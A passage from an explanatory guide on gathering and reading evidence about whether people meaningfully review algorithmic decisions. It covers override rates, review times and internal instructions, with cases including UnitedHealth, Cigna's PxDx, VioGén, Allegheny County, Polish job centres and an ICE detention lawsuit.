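She did not consider the source code and underlying data relevant to the contract claims, and refused to order their production. She also refused to order production of the company's general financial results. She excluded rehabilitation hospitals because a UnitedHealth witness had declared that the company did not use the tool there, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary.

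The plaintiffs had also asked for the name of everyone who took part in decisions to end coverage. UnitedHealth objected that this would mean identifying thousands of current and former employees. Elkins ordered names and contact details only for those involved in the cases of 300 patients. The plaintiffs can use these details to find the people who supposedly did the reviews and compare their accounts with the records. The sample would be more informative if the parties chose the patients at random, but the order does not specify how to select them.

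Discovery is slow and expensive. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* reports that UnitedHealth received another 30 days to produce tens of thousands of documents. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence supporting a class action, almost three years after the lawsuit began. Courts in much of continental Europe order disclosure more narrowly, usually only of documents that the claimant can identify in advance, so a regulator's inspection is particularly valuable there.

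### What employees can reveal

Formal requests work best when the person asking knows what evidence exists. An employee can reveal an unwritten target or a spreadsheet that outsiders would not know to request, as the leaked records of reviews at the insurer Cigna show.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects employees who report breaches of data protection law to an authority. If an employer dismisses someone after such a report, it must prove that it had another reason. Protection for going to the press is narrower and usually applies only if the employee first reported the problem and no one took proper action.

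A leaked document may be incomplete or out of date, and the company can say it misrepresents normal practice. It is more useful if a regulator or claimant can use it to request the original records. An employee who gives a regulator the name of a database or the date of a meeting may therefore achieve more than one who sends a newspaper a few screenshots.

### The trade secret objection

Companies often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. In Austria, a woman identified as CK spent years trying to find out why a mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month. The operator had refused her because of an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, but the information that company gave CK indicated that her credit was very good.

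In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had not explained the assessment properly. That decision became final, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce it, even though the company had provided nothing more. CK challenged the refusal. The next court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed the mathematical formula and the values the company had assigned to her, as well as a list of other scores to check whether the explanation was true.

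In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, "which must balance the rights and interests at issue" (judgment quoted by the blog datenschutz notizen). The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake.

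This prevents a company from ending the dispute just by calling material secret. But a claimant who never sees the material cannot point out what is wrong with it, and a judge may need an expert to understand it. According to a commentary on Mondaq, there will probably be further questions about when and how companies should submit such material, and more work for the authorities.

The ruling concerns explanations of automated decisions, so it does not directly give claimants access to records about human reviewers. Many of those records, such as staff numbers, caseloads and opening times, are less sensitive because they disclose little about how software calculates a score. Instructions for detecting fraud are more sensitive, but a court could examine them privately or let the company black out the warning signs and leave the rules for reviewers visible. A claimant usually doesn't need the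 source code, because it would not show whether anyone had read her file.

### A model request

Claimants should begin by asking the organisation to preserve its records, because even lawful deletion can destroy the only evidence of a conversation between a reviewer and the person concerned. During the 2019 inspection, Deliveroo told Garante Privacy that it planned to keep recorded calls with riders for 28 days instead of a year, to comply with data protection law, and it made the change within three weeks.

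The request should cover a period before the software was in use, if people made the same decisions then. It should include the underlying records as well as averages, and the search terms and filters used to extract those records. The following list is for a regulator or a party to a lawsuit, but someone making an access request can use the parts that concern their own file.

| What to request | Reason |
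|---|---|
| **Volumes:** monthly numbers of cases that the software flagged, that reviewers confirmed or changed, and that have no named reviewer | The totals show how many cases people handled. Cases without a reviewer may be automatic decisions, which the search in Foodinho's expert report could not find. |
| **Staffing:** the number of reviewers on each shift, their hours and other duties, including contractors | Together with the volumes, this gives the time available for each case. It may also reveal reviewers whom the organisation has not mentioned. |
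| **Decision-level logs:** for the claimant's case and a random sample, when someone opened the file, what they looked at, what they decided and when | An average can hide days when nobody had time to review properly, and it cannot prove what happened in one case. |
| **Instructions:** every version of the manuals, messages to staff and screen layouts, with dates | These show what information reviewers had and whether they could change the result. Earlier versions may show that the organisation once required more. |
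| **Training material:** slides, practice cases and attendance lists | Training can describe working practice more openly than a policy does. Foodinho's slides explained how giving up orders could cost a rider guaranteed shifts. |
| **Performance targets:** quotas, bonuses, performance reviews and disciplinary rules | Reviewers who have the authority to disagree may still lose money or risk their jobs if they use it. |
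| **Appeal outcomes:** how many people objected, how many succeeded, and whether they supplied new information | Frequent reversals on the same information suggest that reviewers missed mistakes. A reversal based on a new document says much less about the original review. |

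## Override and disagreement rates

Suppose the tenant's city answers her request with totals for one year. The software scored 20,000 claims and flagged 1,000 of them. Officers confirmed 992 flags and rejected eight. The city can correctly say that its officers disagreed with 0.8% of the flags or with 0.04% of the software's results.

The lower figure is misleading because the officers never saw the 19,000 claims that the software had not flagged. The denominator should include only outputs that a reviewer had the chance to change. If reviewers see both favourable and adverse outputs, the organisation should report the two separately. Someone who lost a benefit needs to know how often officers rejected a flag, and a combined rate would also rise when reviewers turned approvals into refusals.

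The city also has to decide what counts as an override. If an officer fills in the missing address and the software then withdraws its flag, she has changed the outcome, but a system that records only rejected flags will not count this as an override.

An average can hide large differences between reviewers. If five officers handled 200 flags each and one of them made all eight rejections, her rate was 4% and her colleagues' was zero. The tenant would want to know which officer reviewed her file. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior call screeners at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, persistently sent more reports for investigation. Comparing reviewers is fair only if they receive similar cases.

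The period over which the rate is measured also matters, because a new software version or a new instruction to staff can change the rate overnight. An annual figure might combine six months of real review with six months when staff clicked through decisions without reviewing them.

### What the rate depends on

How often reviewers override software depends on how often it is wrong and how well they can tell its wrong outputs from its correct ones:

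r = w·d + (1 − w)·f

Here r is the override rate, w is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the detection rate, and f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers change by mistake. The first term covers the errors reviewers catch, and the second covers the errors they introduce.

The city's rate of 0.8% could come from very different officers:

| Share of flags that are wrong (w) | Detection rate (d) | Correct flags wrongly rejected (f) | Override rate (r) | Wrong flags missed per 1,000 |
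|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0% | 0.8% | 2 |
| 10% | 8% | 0% | 0.8% | 92 |
| 10% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | about 99 |

The officers in the top row review well, those in the middle row miss nearly every error, and those in the bottom row reject flags at random. A low override rate therefore doesn't show how good the review was unless w is known.

A figure for w makes the rate much more useful, because the detection rate cannot be higher than r divided by w. If the tenant can show that at least 10% of flags were wrong, the officers caught at most 8% of the mistakes. She needs only a minimum for w, and she doesn't need f, since any correct flags the officers rejected by mistake would make their detection rate lower still.

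This would not explain why the officers missed so much. They might not have opened the files, or the files might have lacked the information they needed.

### Estimating how often the software is wrong

Appeals are the easiest source of data on wrong flags. Suppose that officers reject eight of 1,000 flags and confirm the other 992. Of the people whose flags they confirmed, 60 appeal and 30 win. If the appeal decisions are correct, at least 38 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, an error rate of at least 3.8%, and the officers caught at most 21% of the mistakes (8 of 38).

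The tenant's lawyer might instead extrapolate from the appeals, half of which succeeded. If all 992 people had appealed with the same success rate, 496 would have won. The error rate would then be about 50% and the detection rate under 2%.

The true figure probably lies between these estimates. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, as with the nH Predict denials that were reversed, so the lawyer's estimate is likely to be too high. The lower estimate counts everyone who did not appeal as correctly flagged, although some may not have understood the letter or had anyone to help them. The city could also fairly ask for appeals that succeeded because of new evidence to be counted separately.

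Reviewing a sample of cases again avoids the bias of counting only those that people appeal. The city could pick 200 confirmed flags at random and give them to an experienced officer who sees neither the score nor the earlier decision. If she reaches a different result in 20 of them, about 10% of the confirmed flags were wrong, or between 6% and 15% allowing for sampling error.

This method can be biased in either direction. The second officer reads the same file, so if nothing in it explains the empty address field, she will probably repeat the mistake and make the software look better than it is. Two careful people can also disagree about a borderline case without either being wrong, which would make the software look worse than it is. Giving part of the sample to a third officer would show how often experienced officers disagree.

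The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This is sensible for finding mistakes, but those cases will contain more errors than usual, so anyone estimating the overall error rate must weight the results to reflect the whole queue. The EDPS also warns that a sample can miss errors that mainly affect particular groups. For example, most flags on people with protected addresses could be wrong even if only 2% of all flags were.

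Planted errors measure the detection rate directly, because the tester already knows which outputs are wrong.

### When there are no overrides at all

Even if an organisation reports that its reviewers changed nothing, the true override rate could still be slightly above zero. Under the statistical rule of three, if no events occur in n cases, the true rate is probably below 3/n. If the city examines 600 flags and finds no rejections, the true override rate is probably below 0.5%.

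The rule comes from the chance of seeing no overrides in n cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true override rate is p. This chance equals 5%, the usual convention, when p is about 3/n. For example, if the true rate is 0.5%, only about one in 20 sets of 600 cases would contain no overrides.

A claimant who has seen only 50 files, none with an override, can rule out very little, because the upper limit on the override rate is still 6%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and represent the reviewers' normal work, so it would not apply to 600 flags from one afternoon that all had the same fault.

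Interpreting a sample with no overrides requires an estimate of w, even when the sample is large. If one flag in 1,000 were wrong, perfect reviewers would still have a better than even chance of finding nothing to correct in 600 cases. If 1% were wrong and reviewers caught 80% of the errors, the chance of no overrides in 600 cases would be less than 1%. With no overrides at that error rate, the city would find it hard to argue that its officers were catching most mistakes.

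### Why Polish job centre staff rarely objected

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. GISWatch, a series of reports on the information society, describes how staff interviewed people at a computer and the software scored each entry from 0 to 8. According to an article published by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Those in profile III had restricted access to employment programmes.

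*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to investigate why staff who could change an algorithm's profiles seldom did. The staff were critical of the algorithm, so their low override rate did not mean they trusted it.

Staff avoided overrides partly out of fear. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, drawing on this research, reports that the staff handbook said the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Staff also had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to intervene.

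Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. An override rate does not count these workarounds, so a low rate can also underestimate how much influence people had. HIIG's article mentions a question with 22 possible answers about the main obstacle to finding work. An adviser who expected an unsuitable profile could, for instance, have chosen a different answer during the interview, and the system would have recorded full agreement with the result.

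Some evidence suggests that w was not small. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the profiling algorithm failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, and they had fitted the formula to their own assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. These findings don't give an error rate, but they make it hard to attribute the rarity of overrides to the quality of the software.

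The EDPS concluded from the staff's working conditions and actions that they were "functionally unable" to monitor the system and intervene in a meaningful way. The government withdrew the profiling after the Polish Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it, but the ruling concerned the legal procedure for introducing the profiling, not how often staff disagreed with it.

### The 95% figure for Spain's VioGén

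Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman will suffer further violence from a partner or former partner. The score affects how much protection she receives. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that police train officers to overrule the score if the evidence calls for it, but officials say officers accept it about 95% of the time.

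The same 95% figure appears in several other places, which makes it look better established than it may be. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* repeats it and concludes that the police leave the decision to an algorithm. The Spanish ministry did not act on Eticas' offer of a free internal audit, so Eticas reverse-engineered the system from outside and may have had no police logs from which to calculate the rate itself. Anyone relying on the figure today should ask for current data, broken down by police force and risk level.

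It also matters whether officers raised or lowered the score in the other 5% of cases. AlgorithmWatch describes officers as able to increase the score by hand. According to a text reproduced by the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk in 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. If officers only ever raise scores, the figure measures how often they thought the software had underestimated the danger, but not how they treat scores that seem too high. Cases already at the highest level should be excluded from the denominator because nobody can raise them further.

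Whether 5% is too low depends on how often the software underestimates the risk. The New York Times reports that about 8% of women whom the algorithm rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, later reported further harm. It also found that, of the women in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had scored 55 as negligible or low risk.

These figures are alarming, but they are not error rates. If a low score means that roughly one woman in seven will suffer further harm, accurate scores could still precede many attacks. A sample of only women who were killed leaves out everyone with the same score who was not. Some women may not report later violence, which would make the software look safer than it is. Police protection may also prevent an attack on a woman with a high score, making the score look wrong. Specialists could better estimate the error rate by assessing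 a random sample of files without seeing the scores.

The EDPS accepts that the 95% figure may reflect trust in the tool, but considers that it raises doubts about whether officers exercise their own judgment. It mentions the figure as something for auditors to examine rather than as proof of failure, much as the Dutch regulator regards a low override rate as the start of an investigation.

### Frequent overrides in Allegheny County

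Staff don't always defer to software. Since August 2016, child welfare workers in Allegheny County have used a tool that scores reports of suspected abuse or neglect. For some of the highest scores, the default is to investigate the family, or "screen in" the report, but call screeners and their supervisors can override this default.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) records that staff followed the tool's default to investigate in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018, so they overrode it in 39%. These figures cover only reports that the tool marked for automatic screening in, and every override changed the decision from investigating to not investigating.

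The county later added a low-risk default, under which the system proposes not to investigate a report that scores from 1 to 12 if all the children are at least seven years old. The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) notes that supervisors can override both defaults "and do so regularly". A single override rate for both defaults would be a poor guide to the supervisors' work, because overriding the high-risk default may leave a child in danger, while overriding the low-risk one may put a family through an unnecessary investigation.

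A rate of 39% is good evidence that staff could disagree with the tool and did, but it does not show that they were right. Suppose 20% of the tool's proposals to investigate were wrong. Even if staff rejected all of those, the other 19 percentage points would be rejections of correct proposals, or about 24% of all the correct ones.

If the dispute is about whether people had a real say, an override that turns out to be wrong still counts in the organisation's favour. But it would count against the organisation under the EDPS's definition, which requires human involvement to improve decisions.

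Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page reports that, before staff saw any scores, they screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. These are disagreement rates, because they compare what staff decided on their own with what the model would have suggested. If staff disagreed with a model in a quarter of cases before they could see its scores and in 1% afterwards, someone should investigate whether the scores gave them better information or merely made them defer. No such drop is apparent in Allegheny, although the 27% and the 39% cover differently defined groups and so do not show that disagreement increased.

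Better evidence about the staff's judgment came from a fault in the tool, which for a time miscalculated some of the scores that call screeners saw. Researchers found that screeners could override the recommendation appropriately in most cases, but had a slight tendency to defer to it where screening out a report required a supervisor's approval.

### Outcomes as evidence in the New York detention case

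The most forceful legal use of such figures came in a lawsuit over US immigration detention. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) must decide, for each person they arrest, whether to detain or release them while the case continues. Since 2013, officers have used a risk assessment tool to help them decide. It could originally recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond, or leaving the decision to a supervisor. According to the lawsuit, ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017.

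The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) alleged in its complaint that ICE's New York office then departed from the tool's recommendations to detain in less than 1% of cases. Because the tool could no longer recommend release, the claimants relied mainly on comparing what happened to people before and after that change, using data that the NYCLU had obtained by suing ICE under freedom of information law (NYCLU, *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*).

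In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, another name for the same case, Judge Hellerstein relied on an analysis of these data by David Hausman, then a doctoral student in political science. From January 2013 to 5 June 2017, the office released people or set a bond in about 29% of 13,532 cases. From then until September 2019, it did so in under 2% of nearly 7,000. An average for the whole period, about 20%, would have hidden the change.

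Among people whom the tool itself rated as a low flight risk and a low danger, 409 of 874 were released or offered bond before June 2017, compared with 12 of 322 afterwards. This drop was even more telling because it was harder for ICE to argue that it was simply arresting more dangerous people.

ICE offered several explanations for the rise in refusals, including that the tool was referring more decisions to supervisors and that officers were departing from its recommendations more often. Hellerstein replied that neither fact explained why refusals had risen so steeply. ICE needed to show that officers were overriding the tool to release people. A rising override rate did not show this, even if it might have sounded like evidence of independent judgment.

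The agency also said that 2,108 of the 2,477 people it arrested in the 2019 fiscal year had convictions or pending charges. Hellerstein considered this irrelevant without evidence that the share had risen sharply around 2017. The data instead showed more arrests of people with no criminal background. An organisation that attributes a change in its results to a change in its cases should produce figures from before and after the change.

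ICE also submitted a sworn statement in which an official said that officers considered each person individually. Hellerstein acknowledged that courts owe agencies deference, but wrote that ICE could not credibly dispute "that which its own data strongly shows". In March 2020 he found that the claimants could likely prove an unannounced policy of refusing release. He barred the office from applying stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017, the same period that had served as evidence for the order.

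His opinion cites earlier cases in which courts inferred a binding policy from the rarity of exceptions. In one, the Federal Communications Commission claimed to have departed from its schedule of fines in only 8 of more than 300 cases. In another, there were 4 exceptions in 100. Claimants could use these rulings against an agency whose staff almost never change the software's output. The agency's best answer would be that accurate software seldom needs correcting, a defence not available for a schedule of fines.

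Hellerstein was more willing to draw conclusions from numbers than the court in Albathani's asylum case. But Albathani had only one board member's output from one day, while the New York claimants had thousands of decisions, an earlier period for comparison, and a group that the government's own tool rated low-risk.

The figures showed much less about any individual case. An immigration judge had already refused José Velesaca bond because of his drink-driving record, so a proper review by ICE might also have ended in detention. The parties later settled, and Bronx Times' *Bronx Defenders secure settlement with ICE to end its secret practice* reports that the agreement secures a fair assessment for everyone ICE arrests but does not guarantee anyone's release.

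## Time per case and caseload

The time reviewers spend on each case can help show whether they read the cases they left unchanged, which an override rate does not show. Any file takes some minimum time to read. An officer who confirms a flag after two seconds cannot have read ten pages in that time, even if she is right to confirm it.

### Finding the review time

If a system records when a reviewer opened a file and when she decided, the difference is the review time. Some systems record only the time of the decision. In that case, if the reviewer finishes each case before starting another, the review can have taken no longer than the time since her previous decision. For example, if the officer confirmed the previous flag at 10:14:03 and the tenant's at 10:14:09, the officer spent at most six seconds on the tenant's file. Both methods need reliable time stamps, which not every audit log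 has.

The other way is to calculate the time per case from the office's capacity, which requires no logs. Suppose six reviewers each work seven hours a day. Together they have 6 × 7 × 3,600 = 151,200 seconds. If the office decides 12,600 cases a day, they have an average of 12 seconds for each.

This estimate favors the office, because it assumes that nobody takes a break, attends a meeting or waits for a page to load. If each reviewer spends one hour a day on other work, the figure falls to about ten seconds. The tenant could do the same calculation by using a freedom of information request to get the team's size and monthly caseload.

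Capacity limits only the average, so the reviewers could still have spent ten minutes on some files and no time on the rest. But it also limits how many cases they can have reviewed properly. If a proper review takes at least t seconds, the team can complete no more than 151,200/t of them in a day:

| Shortest proper review | Most cases the six can review in a day | Share of the 12,600 | Reviewers needed for all of them |
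|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5,040 | 40% | 15 |
| 90 seconds | 1,680 | 13% | 45 |
| 5 minutes | 504 | 4% | 150 |

If a proper review takes 90 seconds, at least 87% of people did not get one. A claimant who knows nothing else about her file can argue that she was probably one of them. If the office replied that its reviewers concentrated on doubtful cases, it would have to explain how they identified those cases without opening the files, and why they did not treat a file with an empty address field as doubtful.

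### How long a proper review takes

Everything in that table depends on t, which someone has to measure. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises organisations to time their reviewers in a test before they start using an algorithm, not only afterwards. The results can go into the data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for many systems of this kind, so a claimant should ask for it. If its own test found that a review took four minutes, the city will struggle to defend a staffing plan that allows 12 seconds.

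Without such a test, either side can time competent staff on a sample of closed files. A sensible first measurement is the time needed to open a file and read all of it once, excluding thinking and phone calls. Timing the quicker members of an experienced group prevents the objection that the testers were slow, and asking a factual question about each file afterwards shows whether they read it. People who know they are being timed may work more carefully than usual, or may hurry, so one session is not enough.

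Adults read about 240 words of English a minute. In 12 seconds that comes to about 48 words, less than many decision letters contain.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal company documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total.

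Cigna calls the system PxDx, for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Its staff listed tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which the company would pay for each. Software compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds, which is faster than the average.

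Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. According to ProPublica, the medical director who signed his letter rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had done nothing else for eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months, she would have had just under ten seconds per claim. If she had worked twelve hours every day, including weekends, she would have had 21 seconds. At 1.2 seconds per claim, she would have needed about 40 hours for all of them.

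The capacity figure is much less dramatic than 1.2 seconds, but it is harder to dispute because it is calculated from only the caseload and the number of working days. The 1.2-second figure depends on how Cigna timed its doctors, which the article does not explain.

The company's business case also suggests how much review it had planned. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, which it later did. A presentation seen by ProPublica estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor look at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, ordinary reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials were expected to save.

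Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and cannot deny anyone care, because the review takes place after the treatment. In its formal answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna described PxDx as a way to find bills whose codes do not meet its coverage policies. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant policy and other basic information, and approved the denial if they agreed. Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate.

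If PxDx only checks codes, a few seconds may be enough for the doctor's review, but the doctor then adds very little because the software has already compared the same codes. Cigna also gave van Terheyden a medical reason, that the test was "not medically necessary", rather than telling him that his doctor had used the wrong code. According to ProPublica, the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid also block wrongly coded claims automatically, but their system does not reject payment on medical grounds.

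The speed of the denials does not show how many were wrong. After the report, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, wrote to Cigna citing figures for refusals to authorise treatment in advance, about 80% of which were overturned. She suggested, as quoted in a ProPublica follow-up, that if PxDx denials were similar, patients were paying for care that Cigna should have covered. The similarity is doubtful, because PxDx deals with cheaper tests that have already been done, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

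### The rulings in Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Six policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) does not settle how long Cigna's doctors really spent on each case, because Judge Drozd had to assume that most of the policyholders' allegations were true.

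Under Cigna's policies, a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. The company argued that it had followed them because, on the plaintiffs' own account, doctors used the system to issue the denials. Drozd held that, even under the standard most favourable to Cigna, the company could not read the policy as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He therefore let the plaintiffs proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans.

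The review time mattered more to the second surviving claim. California law allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny treatment as medically unnecessary. Drozd reasoned that, if the allegations were true, PxDx was issuing the denials, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee PxDx.

But an average review time, such as the 1.2 seconds here, helps only claimants who can show that their own cases went through the process it describes. Three of the six plaintiffs could not show this. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the codes and the policy applied, and that no such letter existed for these three. They suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but had no evidence of this. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that PxDx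 had not reviewed their claims and dismissed the parts of their case that depended on its use.

A fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter in 2016 saying that PxDx had processed one of his claims, so he was too late to sue under California law. His ERISA claim about the review survived because its time limit depended on when he actually knew what Cigna was doing, and he said he had learned that from the 2023 article. Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered the treatment.

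The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one more plaintiff from the case, leaving two, of whom only Samantha Dababneh still has the California claim. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers were questioning its witnesses jointly with those in a similar case in Connecticut. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, set out the two sides' proposal to finish their written arguments on a class action by March 2027. The trial date was 30 November 2027.

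The dispute over a class action will affect how strong the average is as evidence. The plaintiffs argue that Cigna put everyone through the same process. If so, an average for the whole process is good evidence for all of them. Cigna replies in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* that each service has its own policy and that the reasons for denial differ from claim to claim.

### Short reviews that may be genuine

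Some errors are obvious. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of software that treats a very large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma. A reviewer could spot this in three seconds, and her review would be better than many longer ones. A payment flagged twice by mistake may be just as quick to spot.

A reviewer may also already know the case, as the judge accepted in principle when he considered the four seconds spent on Daniel Bock's file. Or a colleague may have read the file, phoned the tenant and written a summary for the decision-maker. The organisation should then have the colleague's notes, dated before the decision. A calculation that leaves out the colleague's hours will underestimate capacity.

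Batch sign-off is the hardest to interpret. A reviewer might study 50 files during the morning and confirm them all at noon, which would appear in the log as 50 decisions in ten seconds. The records from before noon should show whether she opened the files. If she opened each one for several minutes, the speed of the confirmations is irrelevant. If she opened none of them, the batch is strong evidence against the organisation, unless she read the files on paper or in another system. The former employees' statements about unopened files matter so much in the Cigna case because, without them, Cigna could explain the 1.2 seconds as the time for a final click.

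A reviewer's capacity is useful evidence even when she signs off files in batches, because she cannot have spent more hours on them than she worked.

Short review times are stronger evidence that a human review was not meaningful if the working conditions also suggest this. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites research on people who checked posts that an algorithm had flagged on a large social network. They typically had a few seconds for each post, were badly paid and mostly lacked legal or technical qualifications. The study concluded that they had very little real influence. A few seconds might be enough for an experienced lawyer to recognise an obvious threat, but probably not for an untrained worker to judge whether a post is satire.

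### Long reviews that may be empty

A file can stay open while the officer is at lunch, on the phone about another case, or waiting for a slow system to load. If the log records only when she opened the file and when she decided, 20 minutes of absence looks the same as 20 minutes of reading. A record of which documents she opened in between would help tell them apart.

Even real attention can be of little use if the reviewer has the wrong information or asks the wrong question. After van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor evidently considered more than two codes but upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

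So review times are better evidence against an organisation than for it. A time too short to read the file can rule out a review, unless one of the innocent explanations applies, but a long time shows only that a review was possible.

### Why the distribution matters more than the average

The average time per case can be much longer than the time reviewers spent on most cases. If they spend two seconds on each of 90 cases and 102 seconds on each of ten others, the average is 12 seconds. A few files left open overnight can also raise the average by minutes, which misleads in the organisation's favour. The median, the middle value when the times are ranked, is much less sensitive to such files.

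A better measure is the share of cases that took less time than it takes to read the file. The organisation should calculate it separately for each reviewer and each hour, because pressure is rarely constant, as the peaks in Foodinho's data showed.

Comparing review times with file lengths is probably the most revealing test, because people who read files need longer for long ones. If officers take three seconds to confirm a flag whether the file has two pages or 40, they are unlikely to be reading the files, and the city cannot explain this by saying that most of its cases are simple. An officer who knows which page to check might also take the same time for both, but then the log should record that she opened that page.

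Comparing the time officers spend on confirmed and rejected flags is also useful. If they take five minutes to reject a flag and three seconds to confirm one, they may be confirming by default. Part of the gap may come from the form, though, if they have to write reasons only when they disagree.

Review time should also reflect what the affected person could lose. Twelve seconds might be enough to decide whether to send a reminder letter, but it would be hard to defend for stopping a tenant's housing benefit, even if both files were equally short.

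### Minimum times and maximum caseloads in law

Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 14 of the AI Act specifies how long a review must take or how many cases one person may handle. The Platform Work Directive requires staff but does not say how many. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave no ideal time in its draft guidance, and when it announced the final version in July 2025, it warned only that time pressure can affect the outcome. The EDPS lets each institution set its own maximum workload.

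The lack of a minimum review time gives an organisation little protection. The California statute in the Cigna case doesn't set one either, and Drozd still thought 1.2 seconds was too short for oversight. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with the state's law, which requires them to be objective and flexible in each case.

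Some other kinds of repetitive checking have fixed limits. American federal rules for medical laboratories let one person examine at most 100 slides for signs of cancer in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, or nearly five minutes a slide at the maximum. Such a limit is harder to set for case files, which can run from one page to several hundred. A reviewer could also meet a minimum time without reading anything, by waiting a minute for the software to enable the "confirm" button. Managers may treat a maximum caseload as a target, so the laboratory rules forbid using the 100-slide limit that way.

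## Instructions, targets and the power to disagree

The tenant's city could attribute a low override rate to accurate software, and short review times to simple files. Suppose the tenant then obtains the officers' manual and finds the sentence "Do not reject a flag without your team leader's approval". She still doesn't know how many flags were wrong, but she now has evidence from the city itself of another reason for the low rate.

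Internal documents can show which explanation of the statistics is right, because they record what managers asked for and how hard it was for reviewers to disagree. They are usually better evidence against an organisation than for it. An order to follow the software is hard to explain away, but staff may never have read a sentence allowing them to depart from the software's result.

### What to look for

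The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests asking on what basis reviewers can go against an algorithm, in what ways, and whether they can disregard, add to or correct its data. A manual with ten pages on confirming a flag and nothing on rejecting one leaves officers to work this out for themselves. Someone reading an organisation's documents should check:

- in manuals, whether they give examples of wrong outputs and explain how to change them
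- in training slides, how many practice cases end with the reviewer disagreeing
- in performance targets, whether staff do better by agreeing with the software, as the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege
- in escalation rules, whether a reviewer needs a supervisor's approval to disagree but not to agree
- in forms and screen layouts, whether only disagreement requires written reasons
- in disciplinary records, whether managers have punished wrong rejections but not wrong confirmations

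### When only disagreement needs a reason

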